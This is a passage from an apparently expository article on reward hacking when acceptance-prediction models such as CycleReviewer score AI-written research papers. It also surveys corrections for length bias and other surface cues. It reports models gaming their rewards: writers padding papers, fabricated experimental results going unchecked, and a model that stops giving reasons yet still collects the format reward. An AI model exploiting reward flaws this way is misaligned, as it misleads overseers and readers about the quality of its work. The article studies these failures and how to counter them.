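3. The highest- and lowest-scoring papers form a preference pair.
4. Training makes the writer more likely to produce the preferred paper than the other one.
5. The updated writer produces new papers, and the process repeats.

For a reference list $x$, a preferred paper $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$, training minimises

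$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right) - \lambda\log\pi(y_w|x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the writer assigns to a paper, and $|y|$ is the paper's length in tokens. The first term favors a margin of at least about $\gamma$ between the two papers, and $\beta$ sets the margin's scale. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the preferred paper likely. Without this term, the writer began to repeat itself, and its average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

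Dividing by length keeps a paper's token count from distorting the comparison. It doesn't remove any bias toward longer papers that CycleReviewer has learned, because that bias has already influenced which paper counts as $y_w$.

To save time, Weng and colleagues had the writer make up the experimental results in these papers during training. A strong result is a good reason to accept a real paper, but here the writer can invent one as easily as it can add extra words, and CycleReviewer has no way to check it.

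### Machine scores and human scores

Training on CycleReviewer's scores raised the 12-billion-parameter writer's average from 5.12 to 5.36. Selecting papers by score had a much larger effect. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and kept the best, the average reached 7.02, compared with CycleReviewer's 5.69 for accepted human papers.

Three language researchers then judged papers chosen in this way. Each used ICLR's guidelines to score ten papers by CycleResearcher and ten by the AI Scientist. In the table, the human scores for accepted papers and submissions are the actual ICLR 2024 ratings.

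| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| Preprints (CycleReviewer) or ICLR submissions (human) | 5.24 | 5.5 |
| CycleResearcher, without selection | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, while the human experts scored them 1.6 points below. General leniency can't explain this, because CycleReviewer gives accepted papers lower scores than human reviewers do. For anyone who wants to use CycleReviewer as a reward, this disagreement is more important than the result Weng and colleagues emphasise, that their writer beat the AI Scientist.

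The AI Scientist's papers are a rough control, because nobody had optimised them for CycleReviewer. CycleReviewer scored them 0.7 points higher than the experts did, and scored CycleResearcher's selected papers 2.2 points higher. The 1.5-point difference is close to the 1.7 points that selection added, as one would expect if most of the gain from selection existed only in CycleReviewer's score.

This evidence is not conclusive. Only three experts took part, and they were told to look hard for flaws in the experiments, so they may have been stricter than the ICLR reviewers. The experts also judged only the selected papers. Comparing their scores with scores for unselected papers by the same writer would have shown directly how much selection improved the research.

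A file artifact could explain part of CycleReviewer's accuracy. It correctly predicted 74% of ICLR 2024 decisions, on a test set where giving every paper the same verdict would score about 53%. PaperScorer reached 68% on cleaned ICLR papers. Weng and colleagues used LaTeX source from arXiv where they could get it and converted PDFs otherwise. In DeepReview's 2024 data, the same mixture left LaTeX commands in accepted papers more often than in rejected ones. CycleResearcher writes in LaTeX, so if CycleReviewer learned this cue, every paper CycleResearcher generates would score higher.

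Weng and colleagues also report that CycleReviewer predicts a paper's score with a smaller error than individual human reviewers do. This test is easy to pass, because one reviewer's score includes a lot of private opinion. With the variances that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to NeurIPS 2014, a program that gave every paper the average score would pass it, with a squared error of about 1.8 against the mean of three other reviewers, compared with about 2.0 for a real reviewer. That program would be useless as a reward because it can't tell papers apart.

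Weng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They note that CycleResearcher might focus on superficial aspects of writing, because its reward model, CycleReviewer, stays fixed while CycleResearcher changes.

### Later systems

By 2026, research agents commonly used reviews as feedback. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes a closed loop in which a generated review serves as the reward for improving the paper. Several newer systems train models to propose ideas rather than write whole papers, and some of them use citations instead of reviewers' scores.

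*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge on pairs of titles and abstracts to predict which paper has more citations relative to its peers. The judge then serves as the reward model for a second model that proposes ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) similarly uses a reward model that sorts ideas into levels of expected citations. The idea-generating model first learns from existing examples, then produces a group of ideas for each research goal, and training favours those with higher predicted impact. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), the reward comes from a debate among several models.

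Training on citations avoids some of the habits of a particular committee, but it favours popular topics. The abstracts in the citation pairs also describe finished papers, whereas a new idea has no results yet. A writer could imitate the confident tone of a successful abstract without having anything to report. In Al-Amodi's experiment, adding invented numbers to abstracts slightly raised a language model's score.

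Researchers also use the same data to train reviewing models with reinforcement learning. *ReviewRL* (2025) rewards a model for giving a paper a rating close to the human one. The papers are fixed, so the reviewer can't raise its reward by padding them or changing them in other ways. But if someone uses the trained reviewer to reward a writing model, that model could learn to pad its papers.

Some designers now expect models to exploit simple rewards. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write reviews and rebuttals, adds 0.5 to the reward if the text's length is between 2,000 and 10,000 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise, so this term doesn't reward extra length within that range. The system also has a reward for using search tools, which is meant to stop agents from searching endlessly instead of finishing the review.

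### Length bias in chat models

Most of the direct evidence on over-optimisation comes from chat models, which developers train on human preferences between answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an influential earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimised a model against one reward model and scored the results with another that they had not used in the optimisation. The gap between the two scores showed how far the model had exploited quirks of its reward, both when they selected the best of several answers and when they used reinforcement learning. The human check on CycleResearcher is similar, but uses experts instead of a second reward model.

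Length bias is the best-documented of these quirks. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models have favoured longer answers regardless of quality since the earliest work on language models. People choose the longer answer somewhat more often, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and training then greatly amplifies the preference.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement learning method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while increasing the average length only to 1,178 tokens. Its gains matched or exceeded the standard method's, so the added length was largely unnecessary.

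Acceptance data have a similar imbalance. If the length coefficient of 0.47 in the 2026 feature probe reflects length alone, the accepted paper is longer in about 63% of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. Results from chat models suggest that a writing model trained on an acceptance predictor's score would tend to write longer papers, at least up to a conference's page limit. No published study appears to have trained a writing model on PaperScorer's score. A more direct test would be to compare the length, equations and references of CycleResearcher's papers before and after preference training.

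Shortcuts that a writing model could exploit seem hard to rule out before training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a large reasoning model, reports that its reward models preferred longer answers whatever the quality of the reasoning. Tests and corrections made before training often proved inadequate once it began, so the developers monitored length throughout and recalibrated the reward model whenever the model being trained started to exploit this bias. An acceptance predictor that ignores padding in existing papers could therefore still reward some kind of padding that a writing model discovers later.

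The other finding comes from *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which compares training methods that use the same reward model, one whose developers had corrected it for length. Methods that used the model's numerical scores directly showed little length bias, but those that first turned the scores into preference pairs, like the pairs used to train CycleResearcher, showed more. One of these was SimPO, the length-normalised method that Weng and colleagues adapted.

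A likely reason is that a preference pair records which paper scored higher but not by how much. Two papers with scores of 5.3 and 5.4 produce the same kind of training example as two with scores of 3 and 7. CycleResearcher's three papers for each reference list come from the same writer at a setting that produces fairly similar drafts, so many of its pairs may have nearly equal scores. In those pairs, a small advantage in length or polish can determine which paper the writer learns to imitate.

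## Correcting a predictor for known surface cues

A developer who wants to use an acceptance score as a reward can first try to remove its dependence on surface cues. Cleaning the files doesn't remove that dependence. Accepted papers still had more content, figures and citations than rejected ones after Konan and colleagues removed names, headers and reference lists. Calibration doesn't remove it either. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) points out that the formula for calibrating PaperScorer's raw score never changes the order of the scores. If a padded version of a paper scored higher than the original before calibration, it will still score higher afterwards.

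### Comparing similar papers

One remedy is to train on pairs of papers that match on the cue. If both papers in a pair are about graph neural networks and date from the same year, neither topic nor year can explain why reviewers preferred one of them.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *NAIPv2*, trained a predictor this way on ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025:

1. A language model turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups papers with similar lists into topics.
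2. A formula combines each paper's review scores into one rating, giving more weight to confident reviewers.
3. The researchers pair papers from the same topic and year and label the one with the higher rating as better.
4. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model gives the two papers separate scores, $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$. Training adjusts the model so that $\sigma(\hat{y}_a - \hat{y}_b)$, the predicted chance that paper $a$ is better, agrees with the label.

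Once trained, the model can score a paper by itself. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 1,029 papers from ICLR 2025 and compared several ways of forming the training pairs.

| Training data | AUC | Rank correlation with reviewers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single papers, no pairs | 0.633 | 0.237 |
| Pairs of any two papers | 0.739 | 0.400 |
| Pairs from the same year | 0.736 | 0.392 |
| Pairs from the same topic | 0.753 | 0.401 |
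| Pairs from the same topic and year | 0.782 | 0.432 |
| Pairs with the same keyword | 0.556 | 0.007 |

Most of the improvement came from using pairs, though the single-paper model also had an older design. Matching the pairs on both topic and year added another 0.043 to the AUC. Each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.03, so that gain is probably real, but the small differences from matching on topic or year alone could be due to chance.

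Training on pairs matched by topic doesn't remove topic from the score. Suppose the model's score is $q + t$, where $t$ depends only on the topic. Within a matched pair, $t$ cancels out of $\hat{y}_a - \hat{y}_b$, so it doesn't affect the training loss. When the model later compares a paper on graphs with one on language, the difference in $t$ remains in the result. Zhao and colleagues argue that in practice the scores share a common scale. They found that average scores on 13,223 NeurIPS papers rose from rejected papers to posters, spotlights and talks, but this doesn't test whether some topics get an unfair advantage.

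Zhao and colleagues also didn't match on length. If the longer paper in a pair is more often the better-rated one, the model can still learn to prefer long papers. Matching on length as well would leave fewer pairs, but probably enough. A group of 50 papers contains 1,225 pairs, and splitting it into ten length bands of five papers leaves 100. About 23,000 training papers in groups of that size would still supply about 46,000 pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs in about an hour on four graphics processors. The groups can't become too small, however, and Zhao and colleagues blame the poor result for keywords on a shortage of valid pairs.

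Some models read both papers in a pair together, which introduces a new cue, the order of the papers. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) describes one such model, trained on pairs of similar papers because score scales vary between conferences and periods. Before training, the model's rankings correlated with the papers' identifiers, a sign that it favoured one position, but after training the correlation was no longer significant.

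### Subtracting the effect of a cue

Correcting a model's scores takes less work than changing the model. A developer fits a regression that predicts the acceptance score from length and other surface cues, then subtracts that prediction from the score. This takes minutes and needs no access to the model's parameters, but it can make a good score worse.

As in the earlier selection example, let $Q$ be research quality and $S$ a surface cue such as length, on the same standardised scale. Here their correlation is 0.4, because better papers tend to be longer. Suppose the score is $Q + S$. Its correlation with quality is

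$$\frac{1 + 0.4}{\sqrt{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.4}} = \frac{1.4}{1.67} \approx 0.84.$$

Regressing the score on $S$ gives a slope of 1.4. The score includes $S$, which contributes 1, and papers with more $S$ also have higher quality $Q$, which contributes 0.4. Subtracting $1.4S$ leaves $Q - 0.4S$, whose correlation with $Q$ is $\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2} \approx 0.92$.

Now suppose the score was pure quality from the start. The regression still gives a slope of 0.4, and the subtraction again leaves $Q - 0.4S$.

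| Original score | Slope on the cue | Corrected score | Correlation with quality before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q + S$ | 1.4 | $Q - 0.4S$ | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| $Q$ | 0.4 | $Q - 0.4S$ | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The corrected score is the same in both cases because the regression can't distinguish a model that rewards length from one that rewards good papers, which happen to be longer. For a score of $Q + cS$, subtraction helps only if $c$ is above about 0.59, so a developer who doesn't know $c$ can't tell whether it helps.

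An editing experiment could estimate $c$. Padding a paper by one standard deviation raises $S$ by 1 and leaves $Q$ unchanged, so the score rises by $c$. In the first case the score would rise by 1, not 1.4, and subtracting $1.0 \times S$ would recover $Q$. In the second case the score wouldn't change, and the developer would know to subtract nothing. Real padding may also make a paper harder to read, which would make $c$ look too small.

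Subtraction can also reward a writing model for cutting useful text if the model is trained on $Q - 0.4S$. A linear correction fails if the original score rises steeply up to nine pages and then levels off, because it subtracts too little in one range and too much in the other. No published study appears to have tested subtraction on an acceptance predictor.

### Training on edited copies or against an adversary

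Instead of correcting the score afterwards, a developer can train the predictor to ignore the cue. One way is to make a padded copy $x'$ of each training paper $x$ and penalise any difference between the two scores:

$$L = L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda\,\bigl(s(x) - s(x')\bigr)^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the decision, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Another term can do the opposite with damaged copies, rewarding the model for scoring the original higher.

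Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the cue, such as the word count, from the predictor's internal representation of a paper. The predictor learns to forecast decisions while making the cue hard for the adversary to recover. It requires only a measurement of the cue, not edited papers, but training two networks against each other is often unstable.

The two methods have different goals. Padded copies require only that the score stay the same when someone pads a particular paper. The score may still be higher for long papers in general if they contain better research, so the ideal result in the worked example is $Q$ itself. A fully successful adversary removes everything related to length, including the part of quality that correlates with it. In the example, a score uncorrelated with $S$ can have a correlation of at most 0.92 with $Q$, the same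 limit as for subtraction.

If one language model writes all the padding in the edited copies, the predictor may learn to ignore only that model's style of padding. Using copies from several editors would reduce this risk.

Nobody seems to have trained an acceptance predictor with either method, but Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, used edited copies to test eight reward models for chat. Two attorneys prepared good answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, such as fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Adding 419 general-purpose pairs from an earlier benchmark brought the total to 1,203. The reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of test pairs, but one model preferred it in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed answer had lost its caveats.

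Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on general preference data mixed with some of the edited pairs. The share of correct preferences rose from an average of 62% to 70% on the types of flaw where a model had made the most errors. The gain may be small because only about 157 edited pairs were available for training. Correcting an acceptance predictor this way would require edited papers, which take longer to make and check than edited answers.

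### Editing the reward model's last layer

HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the reward model without training it again. In these models, the last step is a weighted sum. The network turns an answer into a list of numbers $h$, and a fixed list of weights $w$, called the reward head, converts it into a score:

$$r = w \cdot h.$$

To find what misleads the model, HARVE takes the training pairs in which it preferred the flawed answer and subtracts $h$ for the good answer from $h$ for the flawed one. The average difference for each type of flaw is a direction along which the model gives undeserved reward. HARVE then removes the part of $w$ that lies along these directions:

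$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

Here $P$ picks out that part, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edited model takes no longer to run than the original.

On the targeted flaws, the average share of correct preferences rose to 86%, compared with 70% from fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 21.1 points over the original models, although their figures for the eight models average to about 24. The method did little for other types of flaw, where the average rose by one point and three of the models got slightly worse.

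Removing a single direction for style, estimated by contrasting long answers with short ones, lowered the average on targeted flaws by 0.8 points. The good and flawed answers in the legal pairs were equally long, so length couldn't have misled the models there. The result therefore doesn't rule out correcting length bias by removing a length direction.

A version of the method could work on PaperScorer. Its acceptance score compares the probabilities of two tokens, so the log-odds are also a weighted sum of the final internal numbers,

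$$\log\frac{p_{\text{accept}}}{1 - p_{\text{accept}}} = (u_{\text{Accept}} - u_{\text{Reject}}) \cdot h,$$

where each $u$ is the list of weights for one token. A developer could estimate a padding direction from original and padded papers and remove it from the difference between the two lists. If that direction also carried information about real experiments, the edit would remove this too.

HARVE has been tried only on professional and general responses, not on research papers. Liu and colleagues also did not use the edited models to train a writing model, which would be a much harder test.

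### Adding penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did run that harder test, with a method called Dynalize. It leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties for bad habits as they appear in the writing model's output:

$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x, y).$$

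For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. Each $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and each habit present subtracts $\lambda = 0.5$ from the score. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 responses with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to score higher. It can add one penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and a penalty is dropped once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

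Baldo and colleagues trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing and measured quality with separate benchmarks.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

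Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The same language model proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. However, scores from a different judge showed a similar gap late in training (3.59 against 4.05).

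These results also come from general responses, not papers. Applying the method to papers would take more compute because the checking model has to read each one in full. Training in these experiments used about 100,000 responses, and the same number of papers, at roughly 12,000 tokens each, would come to more than a billion tokens. A penalty for unused theorems or repeated summaries would be easy to write, but the checking model would have to judge correctly whether a theorem was unused.

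### Citations and replications as labels

A corrected predictor still learns from committee decisions. A developer can instead train it on another measure of success, but each new measure has its own surface cues.

Citation counts are the easiest labels to collect. The citation judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* was trained on pairs of papers matched on field and year, drawn from a set of 720,341 pairs. Its best version picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. The judge is given only the title and abstract from each paper's text, so a longer appendix can't directly help. But matched papers can still differ in how popular their subjects are within the field, and one may have had up to twelve months longer to collect citations. The prompt also includes both publication dates, and in one published example the model's reasoning begins with the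 dates and then turns to the topics.

A citation label also changes what the score measures. NAIPv1, the predecessor of Zhao and colleagues' model, learned from a citation-based measure and reached an AUC of only 0.605 for ICLR decisions, compared with 0.782 for the newer model. This gap doesn't show which label is closer to quality.

Replication would be a more direct check, because a result that other people can't reproduce has little value however well the paper describes it. Each label requires a team to repeat the work, so collecting many labels would be expensive. Replicators also tend to choose papers with public code and affordable experiments, and a model could learn to recognise those traits. Modest claims are easier to replicate than ambitious ones, so a reward based on replication could favour safe, trivial research.

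### Experimental outcomes as labels

When methods compete on a shared benchmark, the measured result can be the label. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language processing. A language model summarised each idea from its paper, leaving out results, names and dates. Given the two summaries and the benchmark's goal, the predictor must choose the idea that scored higher.

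An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea when the two were shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after direct training on the labels, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. On newer benchmarks from other fields, the directly trained model scored only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5, so much of its advantage didn't carry over.

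Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to explain its choices. The reward was +3 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, plus a small reward for the right format. Results from three versions show that accuracy reveals little about the model's reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy on the main test (%) | Accuracy on an independent test (%) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
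| Reinforcement learning alone (DAPO) | 72.7 | 65.9 | Stopped partway through training |
| Examples first, then DAPO | 71.4 | 61.8 | Coherent |
| Examples first, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 67.5 | Shrank to superficial remarks |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of the same reinforcement learning method. The first version of the model stopped producing reasons but still received the reward for format. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. The third version was the most accurate on the independent test, but its responses often justified preferring an idea because it was "more recent", even though the summaries contained no dates. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't ensure that a model produces sound reasons for them.

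This label also makes recency a cue, since leaderboard scores tend to rise over time. Mule and colleagues found that nearly all of their trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. They suggest an imbalance in the data as an explanation and point out that newer ideas often are stronger. Computing power is another likely cue, because a weaker idea can score higher if it is tested with a larger model. Rewording the winning idea hardly changed the models' accuracy, which is good evidence that they didn't depend on exact phrasing.

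The label also covers only research that a benchmark can measure. Konan and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which often has no benchmark.

### Cues that nobody has named

Every correction requires someone to identify the cue first, whether the cue is a variable to match, a quantity to subtract or a habit to penalise. Dynalize automates this step, but only after a habit has appeared in the output.

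Baldo and colleagues tested whether fixing the known habits would be enough. They added about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies to the reward model's original 30,000 and retrained it. In each new pair, one reply showed a habit from their list and the other, which the reward model already rated highly, did not. The retrained model's accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they used it to train a new counselling model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new.

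A developer who checks only how a corrected score ranks existing papers can easily miss such failures. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* compares two released PaperScorer models with a simple logistic regression on word frequencies. As its title says, agreement on how to rank whole papers doesn't reveal whether two models agree about edits to a paragraph. A corrected predictor therefore needs its own tests on edited text, including edits that its developers didn't use to correct it.

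A predictor that passed those tests would still reflect the acceptance decisions it was trained on. Suppose two 9,000-word papers cover the same topic in the same year, but one reports six small experiments and the other reports two decisive ones. If reviewers prefer the first because it contains more work, a model trained on length-matched papers will learn that preference too. Subtracting length, removing a padding direction or penalising repetition wouldn't change the preference, because the papers are equally long and neither is padded. The model would be correctly predicting a decision that rewarded the amount of work.
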